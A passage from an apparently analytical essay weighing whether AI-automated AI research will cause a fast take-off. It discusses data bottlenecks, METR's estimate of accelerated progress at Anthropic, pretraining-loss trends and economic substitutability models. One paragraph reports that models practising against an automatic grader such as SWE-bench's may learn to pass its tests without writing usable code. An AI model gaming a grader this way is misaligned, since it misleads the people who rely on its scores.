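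Yi and colleagues also proved that a simple statistical model retrained in this way converges on the checker's estimate, which may differ from the truth. Let θ* be the truth and θc the centre of the checker's estimate. The checker accepts examples that are close enough to its estimate, so each round of retraining pulls the model towards θc. The model's random errors shrink, but in the long run its squared error settles at ‖θ* − θc‖², which is zero only if the checker has no bias. If the truth is 10 and the checker's estimate centres on 11, a model that starts at 14 will improve until it reaches 11, but one that starts at 10.5 will get worse. So AI systems can accumulate knowledge over generations without collapsing, but only up to the limit of the checker's knowledge.

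### Practice with a reliable checker

Computers can check a formal proof almost without error and run a program against tests in seconds. A model trained on such tasks isn't limited by what its teachers know. It attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned without human examples. It started with the rules of chess or Go and played against itself, making random moves at first. It trained on the results of these games and came to favour moves that led to wins. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games stayed hard enough to learn from. This method works only for activities that a computer can simulate without much computing power.

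Language models usually can't start learning from random attempts. A program that strings random words together will practically never produce a correct proof, so it has no successes to learn from. Patel therefore regards human demonstrations as a hidden requirement of training by trial and error. Data companies hire specialists to polish Word documents, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to produce market research, and by Patel's account each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Reed cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building a practice task to fix a single weakness in a leading model.

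A checker can also measure the wrong thing accurately. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Models that practise against such a grader may get better at passing its tests without getting better at writing usable code.

Researchers also disagree about how far the skills carry over. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge imagines AI that excels at every task people benchmark but still falls short in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because he already sees skills carrying over between areas. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says models still can't check their own work well enough, and that research gets held up wherever a model's judgement is weak.

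For an intelligence explosion, the most important case is AI research. Patel argues that a computer can score this research unusually well, for example by measuring how accurately a new model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat is most of the work. Her objection applies less to predicting text, which is hard to fake if the text is new, than to judgement or usefulness. A laboratory could therefore make rapid progress on prediction and find out only later that it had neglected judgement and usefulness.

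### When the human examples run out

Many of the tasks AI models practice on today come from things people have already made. For example, a company might have a model rebuild a complex program that engineers wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the best material of this kind the human-quality ceiling. To go above it, AI would have to create its own training material, either by designing harder tasks than people can supply or by thinking for a long time to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen.

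Forethought accepts that the lack of human examples will slow progress, but argues that it won't stop the acceleration. If the first step takes time *T* and each later step takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, the steps last *T*, *Tq*, *Tq*² and so on. If the lack of examples makes every step take 50% longer, they last 1.5*T*, 1.5*Tq* and 1.5*Tq*², and each is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if problems with data more than doubled the length of a software explosion.

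The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. At the *r* of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use as their median, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. That acceleration would disappear if good practice tasks became just over 12% harder to produce with every doubling. Forethought gives a reason to hope that they won't, which is that setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. This is clearly true of proofs and programs, but less obviously true of choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn which choice was right.

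### Know-how that nobody has written down

Much of what people know outside the laboratory is never written down. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, mostly by driving, and couldn't put into words everything they learned. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs are in that position now. Negotiating and raising money from investors, for example, have no equivalent of the public collections of code.

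Workers already have some of this knowledge, so a company could record it. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per job. Businesses may refuse because their private know-how sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this by paying very well or by training a separate model for each customer. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

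Some knowledge can't be recorded because it doesn't exist yet. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a market reveals information through what people buy and sell. Nobody can look up how customers will react to a product they haven't been offered. Reed also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. Somebody would have to build and use the drones to find out. An AI could choose better experiments than people do and run many at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

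Forethought answers that AI researchers don't need data about every job in advance if they can invent a better way of learning. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both. Human brains can likewise do much more than the tasks they evolved for. AI researchers could develop a method on mathematics and programming, then test it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If it worked on those, it would probably work in a factory too.

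Reed replies that researchers can't judge a general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought's tests would partly answer this objection, since digital tasks vary enormously. But none of the tests includes voters, enemies or customers who react in ways the designers didn't foresee. A better learner would need fewer encounters with such people, but presumably still some. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether those encounters would take months or years, and both are guessing.

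AI research depends less on the outside world, because a laboratory can observe all of its own work. But according to Forethought, companies have plenty of code to train on and few records of good research judgement. They may have to record how their own researchers work before they can replace them with AI.

### Teaching people and copying models

Even knowledge that people have written down takes a long time to learn. Chollet points out that researchers need longer training as knowledge grows, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers can shorten their studies by specialising, but then they need larger teams. Many scientists spend more than two decades in education and only a few decades more doing research at the frontier.

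AI companies have the opposite problem. Teaching a model is very inefficient, but copying it costs almost nothing. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens is trained on 100,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. Across a million copies, that is 20 million tokens per copy, a tenth of the person's total. Patel similarly argues that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

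Larger models alone wouldn't make the teaching efficient. A common formula for a model's prediction error is

*E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. Making *N* infinite removes only the middle term. The company could then use less text until the last term had grown by the amount it had saved. With the constants from a well-known study of scaling, Patel finds that this reduces the text needed only about tenfold, which is tiny beside the gap between models and people.

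Copying still removes much of the burden that Jones describes, since every copy starts at the frontier of all the fields the model has learned. This favours the narrow view, but the estimates of *r* don't reflect it because they come from human researchers, who carried the burden. If some of the decline in their productivity came from longer studies and narrower expertise, AI researchers might get better returns.

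AI systems would also find it harder than human researchers to learn newly invented methods. Today's models understand the transformer well because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. The original paper alone would have taught them much less. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Because people can learn a new idea from a few examples, AI systems could match them at today's methods but fall behind them at methods the AI systems had just invented.

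Forethought expects companies to teach models each new technique by having AI write millions of varied examples of it, or by making models learn from less data. The experiments on synthetic text cast some doubt on the first option, since rephrased text worked best alongside plenty of human writing. But AI can try out a new training method, and the results would be new data that no human had to supply. An automated laboratory could therefore produce this kind of knowledge itself, as fast as it could run experiments.

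## What AI-assisted research has sped up so far

AI companies have started to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, and a few outsiders have seen the data. If the narrow view is right, software at these companies should be improving faster, even where compute grows no faster than before. If the broad view is right, overall progress should speed up much less, because the work that AI does quickly has to wait for work that it can't speed up, such as running experiments.

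### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

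Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimates. The main evidence METR could publish is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
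| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Also, "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year, but as with Elo ratings in chess, a point near the top may not represent the same improvement as a point further down.

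In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in the rate. He thinks the models that Anthropic hasn't released rule this out. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

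Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two, so small differences near that figure matter to the company. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

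METR's result favours the narrow view on whether the loop has started to matter. It is also larger than some close observers expected. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a single doubling of the pace isn't an explosion if the pace then stays constant, and one year of scores isn't enough to tell whether the next doubling will come sooner. The broad view is mainly about what would obstruct further acceleration, and public evidence is thinnest on that question. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

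### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to the data scientist Ben Lorica in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

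If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
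2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more work, and after several months the necessary speed-up may be about 10.

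Cotra means by this that each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar result: researchers who think ten times as fast would speed up software progress about 3.2-fold. Both calculations give researchers' work and experiments about equal weight, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

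Direct measurements of the researchers are much less certain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which would fit Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that the increase in code still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa (2026) presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR don't share.

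Doubling researchers' output wouldn't be enough to explain Anthropic's acceleration. On Cotra's assumptions, it would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by only 20%. So either AI helps researchers far more than that, or something else has contributed a lot to the acceleration.

One candidate is compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas on. The calculation uses a model of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

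(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

If a company quadrupled both research labour and research compute, software progress would be four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. If research compute did grow that much, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. That would support the broad view, because a laboratory can move only so many chips from customers to researchers before it has to buy more.

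The acceleration may also have come from a change in training methods. nostalgebraist (2024) compares Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts running since that year. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

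This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It would be much weaker if the rate kept rising, because a late change in method should produce only one speed-up. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so the two explanations remain hard for outsiders to tell apart.

Spending on AI shows at least that researchers find it useful. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. In a September podcast, Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI took this growth as some evidence that researchers were getting a lot of value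 from the agents, but warned that part of it might come from researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the figures left out. Denain didn't consider the growth strong evidence of an imminent software explosion.

### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

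A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He used the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so progress at Google DeepMind might have slowed without the extra effort AI supplied. In that case, AI would be a major factor in the gains even though progress did not visibly accelerate. Alternatively, the October report may have missed a speed-up, or Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's role.

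Google DeepMind reported that automating one large part of the work did little for the whole, as the broad view predicted. This is also compatible with the narrow view, whose defenders expect the sharpest acceleration only once AI does nearly all of the research. Anthropic may be further along. According to Patel, Anthropic says its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But leading research is different from changing code without human help, so these figures can't explain why one company sped up and the other didn't.

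### OpenAI's record of prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, researchers can test it on text it hasn't seen. If the test text has *n* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one probability *p*ᵢ, the model's log-perplexity is

−(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

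Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

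Common formulas for prediction error include a floor that no model can get below, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller gains. On the narrow view, one would expect the sharp fall if AI had begun to find better training methods. However, a LessWrong user suggests a more ordinary explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model that appeared around the time of the bend in the curve, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of discoveries by human researchers, and used the chips it had accumulated for a quick series of larger runs.

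At the old rate, two years of progress would lower the score by only 0.044, a drop that takes less than four months at the new rate. So a backlog of that size would explain little of the fall. But gw argues partly that the old rate was unusually slow because pretraining was going badly. If so, the true backlog was bigger. We would need to know how fast the score falls in 2027, after any backlog has run out.

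The score also omits much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems or write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

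The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when prediction error broke its trend but the capability indices didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they make use of writing many tokens before they answer. A model could then be much better at predicting the next token without being as much better at long tasks.

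OpenAI's test text also comes from its own code, so the record is good evidence that progress at predicting programs has sped up, but much weaker evidence about medicine or management. It gives the narrow view some support on the speed of progress, but none on its breadth.

The laboratory that appears to be improving fastest when measured by prediction error shows no change in the trend of its capability scores. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from capability scores, so the two findings support each other less than they seem to.

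### Mathematics as a preview

AI has sped up results most clearly in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By September 2026 they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

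Patel argues that the same thing is about to happen in AI research. He thinks AI succeeds in mathematics because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and that AI research rewards the same strengths. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. Other researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train networks in parallel and carry information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier.

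In *Mathematics Is More than Proof*, Ord warns against reading too much into the proofs. He writes that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson describes a similar worry among mathematicians. They valued proofs partly as a sign that somebody had understood something new, and a proof that comes without understanding loses that value. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural, much as mathematicians have given credit for solving open problems.

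Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask such questions. He agrees that inventing a field like topology matters more to mathematics than settling one more conjecture, but says the priorities are reversed in AI research. A company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and doesn't need a theory of why. Trying thousands of recipes would therefore help a company far more than proving thousands of random conjectures would help mathematicians.

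That is a good answer to the objection about understanding. Patel even concedes more than he has to when he says AI's results lean towards the easily checked parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. Djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. But this doesn't answer Ord's main point, because a list of well-known open problems contains only questions people have already asked.

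The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weaker for checking ideas, because a computer can check a formal proof in seconds, whereas testing a training method means training a model. Small experiments take less time and compute, but they can mislead. Much of the transformer's advantage appears only at larger scale, so an AI that tried it on small models in 2015 might have abandoned it. Mathematics shows how fast AI can produce good ideas when reliable checks take almost no time or compute, but not how fast AI research would go when every serious check needs chips and takes weeks.

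Defenders of the narrow view and Reed both expect AI to make fast progress in areas like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but Reed thinks the gains will stay in those areas. The mathematical results refute only the stronger claim that AI can do no more than repackage what people already know.

To decide between the narrow view and Reed's, we need to know whether gains in checkable work spread to other work. Patel points out that methods developed for one task have spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it is also good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and now use them in many other fields. But he also says that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, still can't do his video editor's job. So far, methods have spread more easily than finished skills. METR's assessment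 can't settle whether gains spread either, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

### More hypotheses and more code

Scientists outside the AI companies already use AI in work that depends on slow tests. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

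The broad view predicted this finding, which favours that view for science in general. But the scientists estimated their own savings, so METR's criticism of staff surveys applies here too. Seven hours is also a modest gain. Someone who works forty hours a week could do about 1.2 times as much in the same time, far less than the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers at Anthropic. A backlog can also grow because scientists have more good ideas, even if they test as many as before or more.

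Software shows a similar gap between early and late stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks can account for a gap of this size. If coding were 36% of the work in a release, and AI made coding 2.8 times as fast without speeding up the rest, releases would rise by 30%.

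This also supports the economic form of the broad view. Somebody has to decide what the software should do, test it with users and persuade people to install it, and AI sped up those steps less. Download figures suggest that demand matters too, because people have limited use for new programs.

A laboratory working on its own models avoids some of these obstacles because it can use a better training method without waiting for customers to adopt it. Even so, the pattern at Anthropic looks similar, with eight times as much code but about twice the progress. Doubling overall progress could still bring the next model sooner. Unlike a better accounting program, that model may then help its developers build its successor by speeding up more of the remaining work.

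### Choosing what to work on

All these measurements count answers or the work that goes into them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, code changes, and experiments. None of these can show whether the researchers were asking the right questions. A company could run twice as many experiments and make no more progress if it chose them half as well.

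Choosing the right questions matters more as AI gets better at everything else. A scientist with time to test five hypotheses doesn't need a good sense of which are promising if there are only ten, but does if there are a thousand. An AI company with a fixed number of chips has the same problem. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff chose the question, and the records don't show how much worse the agents would have chosen.

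A benchmark can't easily fill this gap, since whoever writes it has already chosen the questions. A company could instead record whether a person or an AI proposed each experiment, before anyone knew the result, and later compare how many of each led to changes it kept in its next large model. It could also give researchers and AIs the same amount of computing power and let them choose their own experiments. If the AIs' choices turned out as well as the researchers', that would be the most important evidence now missing for the narrow view. If they didn't, people would still have to set the direction of research, and faster coding and more experiments wouldn't let them do so any faster than they could learn what is worth trying.

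## How fast take-off would be under each view

A slow input, such as research judgement, would delay a take-off by an amount that depends on how fast that input can grow and how well faster inputs can make up for it. A two-input model illustrates how these factors combine, but its starting values are invented.

### A model with two inputs

Let *S* be technical progress in AI. Let *K* be everything wider that AI might need, such as unwritten know-how, the results of slow experiments, institutions and suppliers. Capability, *Y*, depends on both:

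*Y* = [0.5*S*^*p* + 0.5*K*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* determines substitutability, 1/(1 − *p*), which measures how well more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At *p* = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so a large *S* makes up for a small *K*. As *p* becomes very negative, *Y* approaches whichever input is smaller. Benjamin Jones (2025) uses the same family of averages in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to describe how research tasks combine.

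Suppose *S* and *K* both start at 1, and then *S* rises a thousandfold while *K* stays at 1. The table shows the result for several values of substitutability, including some that researchers have used. Davidson and Houlden's value is for research labour and compute, and Erdil and Barnett took theirs from American manufacturing. The two lowest values come from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who study tasks across the whole economy. The March version of their *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses 0.3, and a later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

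| Substitutability | *Y* after *S* rises a thousandfold | Highest *Y* that any *S* could reach | Who uses this value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited (*p* = 1) | 500 | No limit | Illustration only |
| 1 (*p* close to 0) | 32 | No limit | Davidson and Houlden |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | Erdil and Barnett |
| 0.5 (*p* = −1) | 2 | 2 | Illustration only |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 |
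| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Jones and Tonetti, later version |

The same technical advance makes AI 500 times as capable or barely changes it, depending on a number that nobody has measured for AI. The researchers' values for this number also apply to different pairs of inputs, so we can't tell from the table who is right.

When substitutability is below 1, *K* sets a ceiling. At *p* = −1 the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*S* + 1/*K*). As *S* grows, 1/*S* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 2*K*. From then on *Y* can grow only as fast as *K* does. The growth rates show how this happens:

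growth of *Y* = *s* × growth of *S* + (1 − *s*) × growth of *K*, where *s* = *K*/(*S* + *K*).

At the start *s* is one half, so both inputs matter equally. After *S* has risen a thousandfold, *s* is about 0.001. Even if *S* were doubling every month, it would add less than one percentage point to *Y*'s annual growth, and each further doubling would halve that contribution. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made the same point about economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

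The equal weights are arbitrary. If *K* had a weight of 0.1 and *S* had 0.9, the ceiling at *p* = −1 would be 10 instead of 2. Depending less on the outside world therefore raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it.

The model also takes the growth of *S* as given, whereas in the earlier one-input equation that growth depended on the returns to research. If AI research needs *K*, a shortage of *K* will slow *S* too. If AI research needs little *K* but other work needs a lot, *S* can grow quickly inside a laboratory while broader ability lags.

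### Four possibilities for *K*

The narrow and broad views differ partly over substitutability and partly over where *K* comes from. There are four main possibilities.

| Where *K* comes from | Speed of take-off | Likely place | Who argues for something like it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI doesn't need it | As fast as *S*, perhaps years of progress in months | One laboratory | Yudkowsky |
| AI has already absorbed it from human text | Fast at first, then slow once existing knowledge runs out | One laboratory, or several with similar data | Patel, about much of AI research |
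| AI produces it at AI speed | Fast, perhaps after a delay | One laboratory with enough compute | Forethought |
| Only experiments and institutions produce it | As fast as they can work | Many companies and societies | Reed, Vinding and Chollet |

If AI doesn't need *K*, only the technical loop matters. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is then a reasonable guide to the speed, because their equations have no separate term for outside inputs, though they don't claim that AI needs none. They give a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, and about a 40% chance of that much progress in four months or less.

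If AI has already absorbed *K* from human text, then *K* is fixed but large. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and *S* starts at 1, because the model has read nearly everything but reasons poorly. With substitutability at 0.5, *Y* starts at about 2. When *S* rises to 1,000, *Y* also reaches 1,000, a 500-fold gain. Another thousandfold rise in *S* only doubles *Y*. Take-off would look explosive while AI caught up with what people had already written, then slow abruptly. Farrell and colleagues' account of models as cultural technologies implies a similar limit, because it attributes human knowledge to models but not the ability to add to it. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go beyond what people have already worked out, at least in a field where it can check its own answers.

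If AI can produce *K* as fast as it improves *S*, substitutability doesn't affect the result. When both inputs rise a thousandfold, so does *Y*, for any value of *p*. If *K* rises only 32-fold while *S* rises a thousandfold, *Y* still rises about 62-fold at a substitutability of 0.5, compared with twofold when *K* doesn't change. AI might produce *K* by creating its own practice tasks, as Forethought argues it can, or a laboratory might run its own society of agents. The laboratory would also need a reliable way to check what its systems produced, or mistakes would accumulate in *K*.

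The remaining possibility is that *K* grows only as experiments finish and institutions adapt. Reed expects this for jobs that depend on how customers, voters or enemies react. The next table assumes that *S* doubles every month, substitutability is 0.5, and both inputs start at 1.

| Time for *K* to double | *Y* after one year | *Y* after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 2.1 | 2.3 |
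| 5 years | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 year | 4 | 64 |
| 6 months | 8 | About 2,000 |

In the top row, capability little more than doubles in five years, despite a technical explosion. In the bottom row, it rises about two-thousandfold, even though the outside world limits progress just as strictly. So we need to know both that AI depends on slow outside processes and how slow those processes would be with AI's help.

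The answer may differ between the parts of *K*. A laboratory may already have the mathematics it needs and be able to produce code by itself, but still have to wait for a factory. When the parts can't easily replace one another, the slowest essential part has the most effect on the speed of take-off.

### An economy with weak links

Jones and Tonetti quantify the last possibility for the whole economy. In their model, people or machines perform many tasks, and production needs all of them. A "weak link" is a task that holds back the rest. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that its other parts could not make up for.

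Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. The model's explanation is that cheap computing helped with some tasks but left others as slow as before.

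The same arithmetic gives surprisingly small gains from AI. If a group of tasks accounts for a share *c* of the economy's costs and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the substitutability between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.3, infinite software would raise output by about 1%. For all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, the gain is less than a fifth. These figures leave out one important thing, which is that AI doing all cognitive work would also invent better machines for the remaining tasks.

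Their full model includes that feedback. Automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures:

| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than people at a task | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
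| Economic growth in the March version | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| When income becomes infinite, if people stop being essential to every task | After 2100 | Shortly before 2060 |

The newest figures are higher. In Charles Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the highest marked growth rates are 3.0% for the first future and 13.0% for the second. Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040. At that rate, output doubles in a little under six years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and growth would pass that rate well before output doubled in a single year. So even the faster future is probably a slow take-off by Christiano's test, although 13% would be far above the United States' usual growth rate.

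In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but a task that machines can never do would permanently prevent an explosion. If people always had to perform even 3% of the tasks, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the model's slower scenario, these two paths look the same for about 75 years, so economic statistics would show very late which one we were on.

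The model shows why high returns to research aren't enough on their own. With the March figures, each doubling of total research effort produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity in the slower future and 3.3 in the faster one. Both exceed 1, the threshold in the software-only model. But people still do many of the essential tasks, so much of the improvement in machines doesn't reach total output.

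### What the model assumes about AI

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In their faster scenario, machines improve at their tasks as fast as computers have, by about 10% a year. Erdil and Barnett reported that AI software became three to four times as efficient every year. The figures aren't directly comparable, because efficiency in training a model isn't the same as productivity at a job. Still, 10% a year is a modest assumption compared with what AI companies have experienced.

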